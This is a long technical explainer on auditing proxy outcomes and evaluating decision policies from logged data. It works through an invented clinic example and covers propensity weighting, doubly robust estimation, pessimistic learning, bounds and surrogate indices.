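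An auditor can compare a quick behaviour, such as clicking on an article, with a slower one, such as reading it to the end. Clicks are least trustworthy for the kinds of content where the two differ most. The auditor can also ask a small sample of users what they wanted and use the answers to interpret clicks in the full log. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that giving slower behaviour more weight only partly solves the problem, because it is still prone to bias, though less so.

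In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and lists the concerns that remain. At the clinic, perfect predictions of pain at four weeks would still leave function and confidence unknown. Of the 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, 66 treated the recorded label as identical to the outcome people cared about.

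The auditor can also test a number against an outcome that was not used in training. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared a risk score with state hospital records that the score's developers did not have. Children with higher scores had more hospital stays of kinds that can indicate maltreatment. This is good evidence that the score ranks children by risk. Choosing between treatments requires more evidence than a test like this provides. Within each treatment group, patients with more pain relief could have better function, even if the treatment that relieves less pain gives better function overall.

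### Step 5: Compute the break-even value

The break-even value is the unrecorded advantage that would make the option with the worse recorded outcome as good as the other. It equals the recorded gap between them, which is 2 at the clinic, so exercise is better if its unrecorded advantage exceeds 2. The auditor only needs to know whether that advantage is above or below 2.

The recorded gap is an estimate. The clinic has scores for 810 injection patients and 60 exercise patients. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. The auditor should also repeat the calculation for different kinds of patients, because the gap can differ between them.

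Government agencies use the same calculation when they cannot quantify a regulation's benefits. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews US regulations, suggests three ways to judge whether the required benefit is plausible.

The most useful way to handle a missing value is to find an upper or lower bound for it. A property company may not know what its new flats will rent for, but if it needs $800 a month from each and worse flats nearby rent for $900, it can go ahead. If no bound is available, an agency weighing a regulation can look for a comparison with something that already has a value. Failing that, it should say what information is missing and under what conditions the regulation would be worthwhile.

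Sunstein's main example is a 2014 US rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, its measured costs exceeded its measured benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation justified the rule partly by citing the anguish of parents who run over their own children, fairness to disabled and older people, and easier parking, but it did no formal break-even analysis. US agencies valued preventing one death at about $9 million, so a $200 million shortfall equals the value of preventing about 22 deaths. Critics and supporters could at least argue about whether the unmeasured benefits were worth that much.

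The clinic can look for a bound by telephoning patients treated more than a year ago. Suppose that, among patients with similar initial symptoms, exercise leads by 1 to 3 points on function. At the low end of that range, exercise is better only if the gain in confidence is worth more than 1 point. The clinic can ask patients whether they would give up a point of pain relief for that gain. If most say yes, the gain is probably worth at least 1 point. In that case, exercise is at least as good at the low end and better across the rest of the range.

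In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that people who cannot estimate a benefit can put reliable bounds on it. Groups tend to settle on the answer they already favour, and people undervalue later losses, which is a particular problem for late outcomes. One partial safeguard is to have several people write down their ranges separately before they learn the break-even value.

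Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit is more likely than not to exceed the break-even value, because this ignores small chances of a large effect. Suppose there is a 70% chance that exercise's unrecorded advantage is 1 point and a 30% chance that it is 6. The advantage is probably below the break-even value of 2, but its average is 2.5, so exercise is still the better choice on average.

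### The clinic's completed audit

With these invented findings, the clinic's audit looks like this:

| Consequence | Who records it, and when | Share in the log at training time (injection / exercise) | Main concern | Exercise's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pain relief | Nurse or emailed form, at four weeks | 90% / 60% | Many exercise scores missing, but a telephone sample matched the rest | −2 |
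| Worst pain in the first month | Nobody | 0% / 0% | The average may hide bad days | About 0, in the staff's opinion |
| Physical function | Telephone call, after one year | 0% / 0% | Arrives after retraining | 1 to 3 |
| Confidence in managing pain | Physiotherapist, in written notes | 0% / 0% | No column for it | At least 1 |

Exercise's advantage on the unrecorded outcomes is at least 2 points and probably 3 or more, and it needs 2 to match injections overall. The clinic should therefore stop treating the log as proof that injections are better. The least certain entry is worst pain, which rests on the staff's opinion. If exercise leads by 3 points on the other unrecorded outcomes, an injection lead of more than 1 point on worst pain would make injections the better treatment again. Worst pain is also easy to ask about at four weeks, so the clinic should probably add that question first.

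### Signs of a superficial audit

A list of consequences that matches the database columns, or that was copied unchanged from an earlier project, suggests that nobody did the first step. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who adopted the standard accuracy measure for automated essay marking. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark, and some students made 30 to 60 attempts to get it.

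An auditor should also find out whether the team changed its target during the project, and why. Another interviewee set out to predict heart complications of diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely related to the data already available. The interviewee accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and said that a model used in a clinic would need a stricter standard. Several participants had fixed cut-offs for predictive accuracy but were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set minimum standards for both before they start.

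Careful audits usually document individual cases. To define diseases in pets' medical records, one data scientist went through 20 to 30 rounds of corrections with vets, using written notes to find animals the current definition had misclassified. If an audit contains only averages and coverage rates, the auditors may never have checked a record with someone who knew the case.

The entry for the break-even value is often the quickest to check. A usable entry gives the recorded gap, a range for the unrecorded gap and the source of that range. "Qualitative benefits considered" is inadequate because it omits how large those benefits would have to be to change the recommendation.

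## Comparing options from logged decisions

An audit calculates the break-even value from the recorded gap between two options, but simply subtracting one average from the other can get that gap wrong. Doctors don't assign treatments at random, and if they prescribe exercise mostly to patients who respond badly to any treatment, exercise will look less effective than it is. Off-policy evaluation can correct for this under certain conditions.

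### A log of 1,000 patients

Suppose the clinic's log covers 1,000 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe, each with a pain relief score at four weeks. Doctors prescribed exercise to 10% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones.

| | Injection patients | Average relief | Exercise patients | Average relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 450 | 8 | 50 | 6 |
| Severe cases | 250 | 4 | 250 | 2 |
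| Everyone | 700 | 6.57 | 300 | 2.67 |

Within each group, the injection leads by 2 points. Across the whole log it leads by 3.9, because 83% of the exercise patients are severe cases, compared with 36% of the injection patients. The average outcome would be (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 if the clinic gave all 1,000 patients the injection, and (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 if it gave them all exercise. A good estimator should recover these two values from the log.

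An imbalance like this can reverse a ranking. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that places advertisements below either videos or images. In its log of 400 users, 8% of the ads below videos got a click, against 6% of those below images. But people who like videos click more on both kinds of ad, and most of them saw the ads below videos. Giving users who like videos and users who don't equal weight changes the figures to 6% for videos and 8% for images, which is the right order. The corrected result is fragile, though, because only one of the 50 video-averse users who saw an ad below a video clicked. If four had clicked, the corrected rate would again be higher for videos.

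### Predicting the outcome

The direct method starts with a model, q̂(x, a), that predicts the recorded outcome of each option in each situation. Analysts train it on the log and then average its predictions for the options that the new policy π would choose:

V_direct = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a)

Here n is the number of cases and xᵢ is the situation in case i. At the clinic, a model that includes severity predicts 8 or 4 for the injection and 6 or 2 for exercise, depending on the patient's severity, so the estimates are 6 for the injection and 4 for exercise. A model that omits severity predicts 6.57 for every patient given the injection and 2.67 for every patient given exercise, so its estimates are the same as the raw averages.

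The predictions have to be accurate for the choices the new policy would make. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that analysts typically build the model without knowing that policy, so it may fit best in situations that don't matter for the comparison. Only 50 of the clinic's 1,000 rows concern exercise in mild cases, so a model could fit the log well overall and still be badly wrong about those 50.

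### Weighting by propensity

Inverse propensity weighting does without a model of outcomes. It gives a row more weight if the logging policy was unlikely to make that choice. If pᵢ is the propensity of the option chosen in case i, and rᵢ is the recorded outcome, then

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

V_weighted = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ

To evaluate a policy of exercise for everyone, the analyst gives injection patients a weight of zero. A mild case had a 10% chance of getting exercise, so each of the 50 who got it represents ten mild patients. Each severe exercise patient represents two. The estimate is

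(50 × 10 × 6 + 250 × 2 × 2) / 1,000 = 4

For the injection, the weights are 1/0.9 for mild cases and 2 for severe ones, and the same calculation gives 6.

The method requires correct propensities, and the original decision-makers must have had some chance of making every choice that the new policy would make. An analyst who ignored severity would estimate the propensity of exercise at 30% for everyone. All 300 exercise patients would then get the same weight, and the estimate would return to 2.67.

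Chance also affects the result. Suppose 60 mild patients happen to get exercise instead of 50, with the same average scores. The weights now add up to 1,100, although the clinic has only 1,000 patients, and the estimate rises to 4.6. Self-normalised weighting, which Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommend, divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

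V_self-normalised = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This gives 4,600 / 1,100 = 4.18. If the clinic adds 10 points to every score, the self-normalised estimate rises by 10, as it should, while the plain one rises by 11. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias, but this disappears as the log grows.

Another way to limit the effect of chance is to subtract a baseline β from every outcome before weighting, then add it back:

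V_baseline = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · (rᵢ − β)

Analysts can calculate the best value of β from the log. At the clinic it is 5.6, and the estimate with 60 mild exercise patients is 4.04. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that in a large enough log the best baseline is at least as accurate as self-normalisation and usually more accurate. Jeunen still considers self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs.

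### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighted data to correct them:

V_doubly robust = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The last bracket is the model's error in a case where the outcome is known. Suppose the clinic's model omits severity and predicts 2.67 for every exercise patient. In the original log, the 50 mild patients did better than predicted by 3.33 points, and the 250 severe patients did worse by 0.67. With the right weights, the average correction is

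(50 × 10 × 3.33 − 250 × 2 × 0.67) / 1,000 = 1.33

which brings the estimate to 4. If instead the model is right and the propensities are wrong, the errors average zero within each group, so the weights do no damage and the estimate is again 4. If both omit severity, the estimate is 2.67. The method gives analysts two chances to account for severity, but they have to take at least one.

Small errors in the predictions and the propensities bias the doubly robust estimate less than they bias the direct method or plain weighting. In the analysis by Dudík and colleagues, its bias depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose the model's predictions for exercise are 1 point too high and the propensities are off by a tenth. The direct method is then wrong by 1 point and plain weighting by 0.4, but the doubly robust estimate is wrong by only 0.1.

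The researchers tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, where the correct label for every case is known. For each case, they chose one label at random and recorded only whether that label was correct. The doubly robust estimates had smaller errors than plain weighting, and the direct method, with a simple linear model, had a much larger bias than either. Classifiers trained with doubly robust estimates also made fewer mistakes than those trained with plain weighting. However, the researchers knew the propensities exactly because they had made the random choices themselves, and exact propensities can't be known when a group of doctors makes the choices.

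*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes the doubly robust estimator as a natural default for logs of limited size. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) cautions that this estimator does not always improve on simpler methods in practice, so it makes sense to calculate several estimates and investigate any disagreement between them.

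### The corrected log still favours the injection

Correcting for severity reduces the injection's lead from 3.9 points to 2. The part that disappears came from the mix of patients, which had made exercise look worse than it was. An advisor trained on the corrected estimates will still recommend the injection.

If the unrecorded benefits are the same as in the original example, exercise is actually better, by 9 to 7. None of the formulas can recover this, because the only outcome they contain is rᵢ, pain relief at four weeks. A weight of 10 makes one patient's pain score count as ten patients' scores, but it adds no information about that patient's function a year later.

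The correction is still worth making because it changes the break-even value. Suppose the clinic telephones former patients and estimates exercise's unrecorded lead at 3 points. It would keep recommending the injection if it used the raw gap of 3.9, but would switch to exercise if it used the corrected gap of 2.

### Rarely tried options

Weighting depends on overlap, a weaker form of full support that applies only to the choices the new policy would make. The estimate gets noisier as the propensities of those choices shrink. The table shows the standard error of the estimated value of exercise at the clinic, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 within each group. The propensity of exercise in severe cases stays at 50%.

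| Propensity of exercise in mild cases | Expected number of such patients | Weight on each | Standard error, plain weighting | Standard error, doubly robust with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 1.75 | 1.13 |

In the bottom row, five patients represent half the clinic. A good model reduces the noise but cannot remove it, because those five patients' results still vary. Weights in real logs can be far larger. Ma and colleagues found one of 49,000 in a public advertising log of 21 million rows.

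Even a well-randomised log contains less evidence than its size suggests. Lee and colleagues note that if a company chooses among K messages with equal probability, a policy that always picks the same message for a given user agrees with the log in only about one case in K. With five messages, about four-fifths of the rows show the result of a message the policy would not have picked. A small improvement may be impossible to detect, and a carelessly calculated confidence interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better even if none is.

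A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. According to Swaminathan and Joachims, a lower cap reduces the noise but increases the bias. At the clinic, a cap of 5 halves the weight on mild exercise patients, which lowers exercise's estimated value from 4 to 2.5. The injection's weights are all below the cap, so its estimate stays at 6. When outcomes are positive scores, clipping can only lower an estimate, and it lowers the estimates of rarely tried options most. An analyst should report how much clipping lowered each option's estimate.

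If doctors never prescribe exercise to mild cases, weighting cannot make up for the missing data. The weights for an exercise-for-all policy would then average about 0.5 instead of 1, a warning that half the relevant patients are missing. A model can still predict outcomes for mild cases by assuming that exercise is 2 points worse than the injection, as it is in severe cases. That assumption is true in this example, but the log contains no evidence for it.

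The surest remedy is to keep trying each option occasionally. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a university that sees grades only for the students it admits. The paper builds on earlier work showing that the university can learn the best policy only if every applicant has some chance of admission. If that chance is small, the weights again make learning unstable, so the paper's method also learns from the characteristics of rejected applicants, which made training more stable in its experiments.

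At the clinic, a doctor could reasonably choose at random between two treatments that seem equally suitable, but doing so would be much harder to justify for a patient who clearly needs one of them.

### When the log omits the reason for a choice

The calculations so far assume that the log includes severity. If it doesn't, severity is a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the log that affected both the doctor's choice and the result. An analyst who has to estimate the propensities will then get 6.57 and 2.67 from every method, however large the log is.

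In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) call such information "soft information" and give interviews, free text and unlogged history as examples. A physiotherapist's impression that a patient is unlikely to do the exercises would be a typical case.

Recording the true propensities when each choice is made offers some protection. Suppose software had used severity to choose the treatments and had logged its probabilities of 10% and 50%. If engineers later deleted the severity column, weighting with the logged probabilities would still give 6 and 4. The direct method would fail because its model needs severity to predict correctly. This protection is lost if doctors often overrule the software.

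Logged propensities can also help detect missing information. Ma and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the logging policy. If the clinic's log omits severity, the best such model would predict a 30% chance of exercise for everyone, while the logged propensities are 10% and 50%. The mismatch means either that the policy used information no longer in the log or that the imitating model is too simple.

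### Marking down uncertain options

Off-policy learning uses these estimates to search for the best policy, so it tends to select policies whose value is overestimated. Swaminathan and Joachims give an extreme example. In a version with positive scores, one of 100 options earns 2 points in each situation and the rest earn 1. The logging policy chooses at random, and every row concerns a different situation. A policy that repeats the logged choices gets a weight of 100 on every row, so its estimated value is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. Self-normalisation prevents this particular error by keeping the estimate between 1 and 2.

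Luck can mislead a comparison even when the estimates are sound. Suppose the clinic has tried 20 unusual treatments on four patients each, each treatment is truly worth 5 points, and patients' scores have a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest of the 20 mean scores will be about 9.7. A clinic that picked the treatment with the highest mean score would choose that one over a well-tested treatment worth 6.

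Pessimistic learning deals with this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the simplest version, the lower confidence bound rule, which chooses the option with the highest value of

average outcome − c · s / √(number of trials)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and c sets the degree of caution. With c = 2, the lucky treatment's score falls from 9.7 to 4.7. A treatment with an average of 6 over 400 patients falls only to 5.5, so the rule selects it. Similar methods penalise whole policies. Swaminathan and Joachims subtract a multiple of the estimate's standard error, which discourages choosing policies that differ a lot from the logging policy.

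The same penalty can also make the rule reject the better option. Suppose the clinic now records every outcome, and the averages match the true totals, with the injection averaging 7 across 400 patients and exercise averaging 9 across ten patients. With c = 2, the injection scores 6.5 and exercise 5.8, so the rule picks the injection. Exercise would need at least 17 patients to score higher, and the clinic will not get them if its advisor stops recommending exercise.

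Pessimism also adds to the disadvantage from missing outcomes. If the same clinic logged only pain relief, the penalised scores would be 5.5 for the injection and 0.8 for exercise, a gap of 4.7 instead of 2. Even if someone then established that exercise has an unrecorded lead of 4 points and added it to the score, the rule would still choose the injection.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the log covers well, and that its possible loss depends on how uncertain the best option is. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a learner avoids thinly covered choices even if their true value might be high. The rule therefore works best when the logging policy already favoured the best option. If doctors prescribed few exercise programmes because they too saw patients only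 at four weeks, the penalty biases the new policy against those programmes as well, even if they help more later.

Whether to use a pessimistic rule depends on which mistakes one is more willing to risk, and mathematics alone can't settle that choice. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that pessimistic, neutral and even optimistic rules can all come close to the best possible worst-case performance. The choice also depends on how long the policy will be used. Sentenac (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, recommends starting with pessimism when a policy may be used only briefly, then gradually moving towards a rule that favours uncertain options to learn about them.

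Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022) found in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* that recommender systems did better when they ranked items by cautious (pessimistic) estimates from click models than when they used weighting methods or ignored uncertainty. The finding is about how well the method learns from clicks and doesn't address whether clicks are the right outcome.

Caution about untested treatments is usually sensible for a clinic. But the team should list every option that has a higher average than the recommended one and ranks below it only because of the penalty. Those options are the best candidates for a small trial.

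### Bounds when only some outcomes are known

Analysts who cannot rule out hidden confounding can still calculate the highest and lowest average result each option could have. Suppose pain relief is scored from 0 to 10. The 300 exercise patients scored 800 points in total. If the other 700 had done exercise, they would have added between 0 and 7,000 points, so the average for exercise across all 1,000 patients is between 0.8 and 7.8. For the injection, the range is 4.6 to 7.6. These ranges overlap, so analysts cannot rank the treatments from the log without some assumption about how doctors chose between them.

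Logged decisions support firmer conclusions when the right decision depends on a fact that the decision does not change. Suppose the clinic has a rule for referring patients to a surgeon, and a referral is right if a scan would show a serious spinal problem. An alternative rule gives a different answer from the current one for 200 patients, of whom 150 have scan results. The alternative was right for 110 of those 150 and the current rule for the other 40.

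The worst case for the alternative is that the current rule was right for all 50 patients without a scan. The alternative would then be right for 110 patients and the current rule for 90, so the alternative makes at least 20 fewer mistakes whatever the missing scans would have shown. If the clinic had results for only 100 of the 200 patients, and the alternative was right for 73 of those, the worst case would be 73 to 127, and the clinic could not tell which rule was better. The worst-case test in the bail study used similar reasoning.

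Liu and colleagues develop this idea for rules that affect two groups of people. They judge a rule by its error rate in each group and by the difference in how often it selects members of each group. A rule is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other rule improves one of these measures without worsening another. Liu and colleagues prove that an analyst can check this by filling in each missing outcome as if the current rule had been right, rather than checking every possible set of missing outcomes.

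If the current rule falls short of the frontier even then, the method constructs a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups, without widening the difference in selection, whatever the missing outcomes are. It also calculates the size of the guaranteed improvement. A rule that passes this check may still fall short of the frontier. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and the particular measures of error and fairness described above. The October 2026 draft contains no application to real data, and a statistical test that accounts for limited sample size is still in development.

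The method also needs some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of person. Without any scans, all 200 disputed patients would count in favor of the current rule in the worst case, and no alternative could win. The same problem arises at the clinic with function and confidence, which no row records, so any useful bound has to come from outside the log.

### Which method fixes which problem

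| Method | Options went to different kinds of patients | An option has few trials | The log omits the reason for a choice | An outcome is in no row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Yes, if the model is accurate | Fills the gap by assumption | No | No |
| Propensity weighting | Yes, if the propensities are accurate | No, the estimate becomes noisy | Only with true logged propensities | No |
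| Self-normalised or baseline weighting | Yes, if the propensities are accurate | Usually reduces the noise | Only with true logged propensities | No |
| Doubly robust | Yes, if either part is accurate | Reduces the noise if the model is good | Only with true logged propensities | No |
| Pessimistic learning | Only through the estimates it uses | Avoids lucky options, but may reject good ones | No | No |
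| Bounds | Gives a range | Gives a wide range | Gives a range that allows for it | No |
| Assigning options at random | Yes | Yes, with enough patients | Yes | No |

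## Using early signals to stand in for late outcomes

Physical function at one year is a late outcome, so the clinic has several ways to bring it into the decision:

| Choice | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the late outcome | Time | The advice reflects old practice |
| Model the delay | Some results that arrive early, and a record of how quickly each option's results come in | Useless until the first results arrive |
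| Predict the late outcome from early measurements | Older cases with both measurements | Fails if an option changes the early measurement but not the late outcome |
| Combine a few late results with many early ones | Late results for some cases under every option | Noisy if late results are very few |

### Waiting and modelling the delay

Waiting for the late outcome avoids any assumption about how early and late outcomes are related, but it delays learning, and a large organisation has to wait as long as a small one. Lee and colleagues, who studied Thumbtack's push notifications, point out that more traffic lets a team detect smaller effects but doesn't make a purchase happen sooner. They simulated a system that learned which message to send while its results came in 0, 7 or 14 days late. Each day of delay postponed learning by a day, and with a 14-day delay the system had still not settled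 on a policy after 60 days. Waiting is most practical where the options rarely change, so it suits a clinic that offers the same exercise programme for years better than a podcast service with a new catalogue every week.

If results trickle in, analysts can correct for the ones still to come. In the earlier recovery example, 70% of exercise patients eventually recovered. Suppose the clinic knows from old, complete cases how quickly exercise patients recover, and its log contains three groups of them:

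| Treated | Patients | Share of eventual recoveries that have happened by now | Recoveries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | 100 | 80% | 56 |
| Three months ago | 100 | 50% | 35 |
| One month ago | 100 | 20% | 14 |

Counting all patients with no recorded recovery as failures gives 105 recoveries among 300 patients, or 35%. A simple delay model instead weights each patient by the share of recoveries that should be visible so far. The 300 patients then count as 80 + 50 + 20 = 150, which gives the true recovery rate of 105 / 150, or 70%.

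More elaborate delay models handle results that hadn't arrived when the data ended, or that arrive only as totals. All of them require knowing how long results take for each option. If the clinic applied the injection's timetable, in which every recovery happens within four weeks, to the exercise patients, its estimate for them would return to 35%. A delay model also can't help with one-year function, because none of those results have arrived three months after treatment.

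### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement that analysts use to predict a late outcome, as cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, call this the modern standard for estimating long-term effects from short experiments. It has four steps:

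1. Collect older cases that include both the early measurements and the late outcome. These records don't have to show which option each person received.
2. Use them to fit a model that predicts the late outcome Y from the early results s and the person's initial characteristics x. The prediction is the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = average of Y among older cases with early results s and characteristics x.
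3. Calculate the index for every recent case.
4. Compare its average between options, adjusting for differences in who received each one, for example by propensity weighting.

Suppose the clinic gives every patient a strength test at four weeks, and its older records show that function at one year is, on average, half the gain on the test. Recent injection patients gained 2 points and exercise patients gained 6, so the index predicts 1 point of function for injection and 3 for exercise. In this example, those predictions match the true values. The injection led by 2 points on pain relief alone, but adding predicted function brings both treatments to a total of 7. Exercise's advantage in confidence would break the tie, but the strength test doesn't measure confidence.

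The calculation is valid under three assumptions. The first is that the recent data contain no hidden confounding, which random assignment guarantees.

The second assumption, surrogacy, is that knowing which treatment a patient had does not improve the prediction of function once analysts know the patient's early results and characteristics. This requires the treatment's whole effect on function to pass through the surrogates. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), it also requires that no unlogged factor influences both the early and the late outcome. Motivated patients, for example, may try harder in the strength test and also stay active all year. The older records would then show half a point of function for each point of strength, even if a point of strength gained through treatment adds only 0.2 points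 of function. Analysts using the index would estimate that exercise adds 3 points of function when it adds only 1.2. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a variant for data with this kind of hidden influence.

The third assumption, comparability, is that early results predict the late outcome the same way in older and recent cases. The older cases must also cover the range of early results seen in the recent ones. If no earlier patient gained more than 5 points, the prediction for a gain of 6 is a guess.

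Athey and colleagues prove that violations of these assumptions can't be detected from the two datasets alone, because neither contains the option, the early results and the late outcome for the same person. If the clinic's older records include the treatment, the clinic can test surrogacy by comparing function between injection patients and exercise patients who had the same test gain.

#### How well the index has worked

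Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job training programme for people on welfare in California. A randomised trial in Riverside followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's late results, fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places, and used it to estimate the nine-year effect from Riverside's early results. With six quarters of data, their estimate was 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters alone was higher, at 11.7 points, because the programme helped most at the start. Using the early effect on a metric to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric is a common shortcut that industry practitioners call an "autosurrogate", according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026).

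With only one quarter of data, however, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points. Someone without the nine-year results could not have known that six quarters were enough and one was too few. The six-quarter test was also fairly easy, since the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of surrogate sets that have matched long-term results in several studies.

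A policy can also be trained on an index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business that wanted to maximise revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on the real 18-month figures. The policy trained on the index detectably beat the existing policy, but policies trained directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not.

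Hartog and colleagues found less encouraging evidence in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability hold and the relations are linear, the formula that predicts late outcomes from early ones should also predict late treatment effects from early effects. But the formula relating late effects to early effects differed from it by far more than chance would explain (p = 0.00002). One likely reason is that many online experiments continue to treat people after the early measurements end. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that earlier work on surrogates mostly studied the late effects of short treatments, such as a training course. An advisor is closer to a continuing treatment, because it makes new recommendations on every visit.

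Hartog and colleagues instead treat each finished experiment as one data point. For a new experiment, their method finds past ones with a similar pattern of early effects, then fits a line that predicts the effect on day 55 from effects in the first 20 days. The method was more accurate than two simplified surrogate methods. They could not compare it with the full surrogate index, which needs data on individual users. The approach suits a platform that has completed hundreds of long experiments, but few clinics have completed even ten.

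### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the injection masks pain during the strength test. Patients push harder and gain 8 points instead of 2, but their function a year later is still 1. The index predicts 4, so the injection's total appears to be 10, against 7 for exercise, although their true totals for pain relief and function are equal. An advisor that ignored function would have put the injection ahead by 2, and using the surrogate increases this error to 3.

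This is the surrogate paradox, in which an option improves a surrogate that is positively correlated with the late outcome, yet makes the late outcome worse. Compared with exercise, the injection raises the test gain by 2 points and lowers function by 2.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out. Applied to the injection, they are:

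- Under either treatment, patients with higher test gains tend to have better function.
- For any given test gain, injection patients are at least as likely as exercise patients to exceed it.
- Among patients with the same test gain, those who had the injection do at least as well on function as those who had exercise.

The first two can hold at the clinic, but masking violates the third. With a test gain of 8, an exercise patient could expect 4 points of function, but an injection patient gets 1.

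A strong correlation between the surrogate and the late outcome does not rule out the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox is possible even if improving the surrogate causes a better outcome on average. This can happen because an average may combine very different people. Suppose a new treatment adds 4 points of strength in three-quarters of patients, who are already strong enough for daily life and gain no function from it. The remaining quarter are frail. They lose 4 points of strength, and lose 1 point of function for each point of strength lost. The treatment therefore lowers average function by 1 point. Multiplying the averages would instead suggest a gain of 0.5 points, because strength rises by 2 points on average and each point of strength adds an average of 0.25 points of function. If the log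 records frailty, an index that includes it can avoid this mistake by making separate predictions for the two groups.

Adding surrogates can help when an option affects one of them misleadingly. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index fitted on informative advertisements, whose clicks often lead to purchases. That index would overrate a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. Similarly, the clinic could repeat the strength test after the injection has worn off.

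Analysts can also state how large a direct effect they consider possible. Suppose comparability holds and, among people with the same early results, the choice of treatment shifts the late outcome by at most c points. Athey and colleagues prove that the true difference between treatments is then within c points of the estimate. At the clinic, the injection's predicted lead in function is 1 point, so if c could be more than 1, analysts can't be sure which treatment is better. If they can't limit either c or the range of the outcome, they can't rule out any value for the true difference.

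An advisor that searches thousands of options is particularly exposed to the paradox, because a few of them will probably raise the surrogate without improving the later outcome.

### Five checks before training on a proxy

Lee and colleagues propose a protocol for deciding whether to trust a fast proxy. It requires a log in which the system chose options at random with known probabilities. The checks come in a fixed order:

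1. Alignment: rank the options by their average proxy score and by their average late outcome. The two rankings should agree.
2. Need for personalisation: compare a personalised policy with sending everyone the single best message. If the simpler policy does as well, use it.
3. Learnability: replay the log step by step to find out how quickly a system would learn from this proxy.
4. Sound estimates: calculate confidence intervals correctly and check whether the log is large enough to detect a plausible improvement.
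5. Time: add up how long the proxy takes to arrive, how long the test needs to collect enough users, and how long the late outcome takes to appear.

The alignment check is the one that detects the surrogate paradox. Lee and colleagues built a synthetic test with five options to show why a simpler check, the correlation between proxy and outcome across users, fails. The proxy was the true outcome plus noise and a bonus that depended on the option, and the worst option got the largest bonus. The correlation across users was +0.77, but the proxy ranked the five options in exactly the reverse of their true order (a rank correlation of −1.0). A policy that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than choosing at random. When the best option got the largest bonus instead, the correlation across users was almost the same, at +0.80, but the policy found the best option.

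The correlation across users is high in both versions because users who go on to buy have higher proxy scores than those who don't, whichever message they received. This correlation is little help in determining which message leads to more purchases.

A proxy can pass the alignment check and still be unsafe. In a second test, on public data about forest types, Lee and colleagues used a classifier's confidence as the proxy and gave rare types more and more weight in its training. At a middle setting, the correlation across options was still +0.21, but maximising the proxy did 27% worse than always choosing the best single option. Lee and colleagues therefore advise teams to reject a proxy with a clearly negative correlation and to test any other live.

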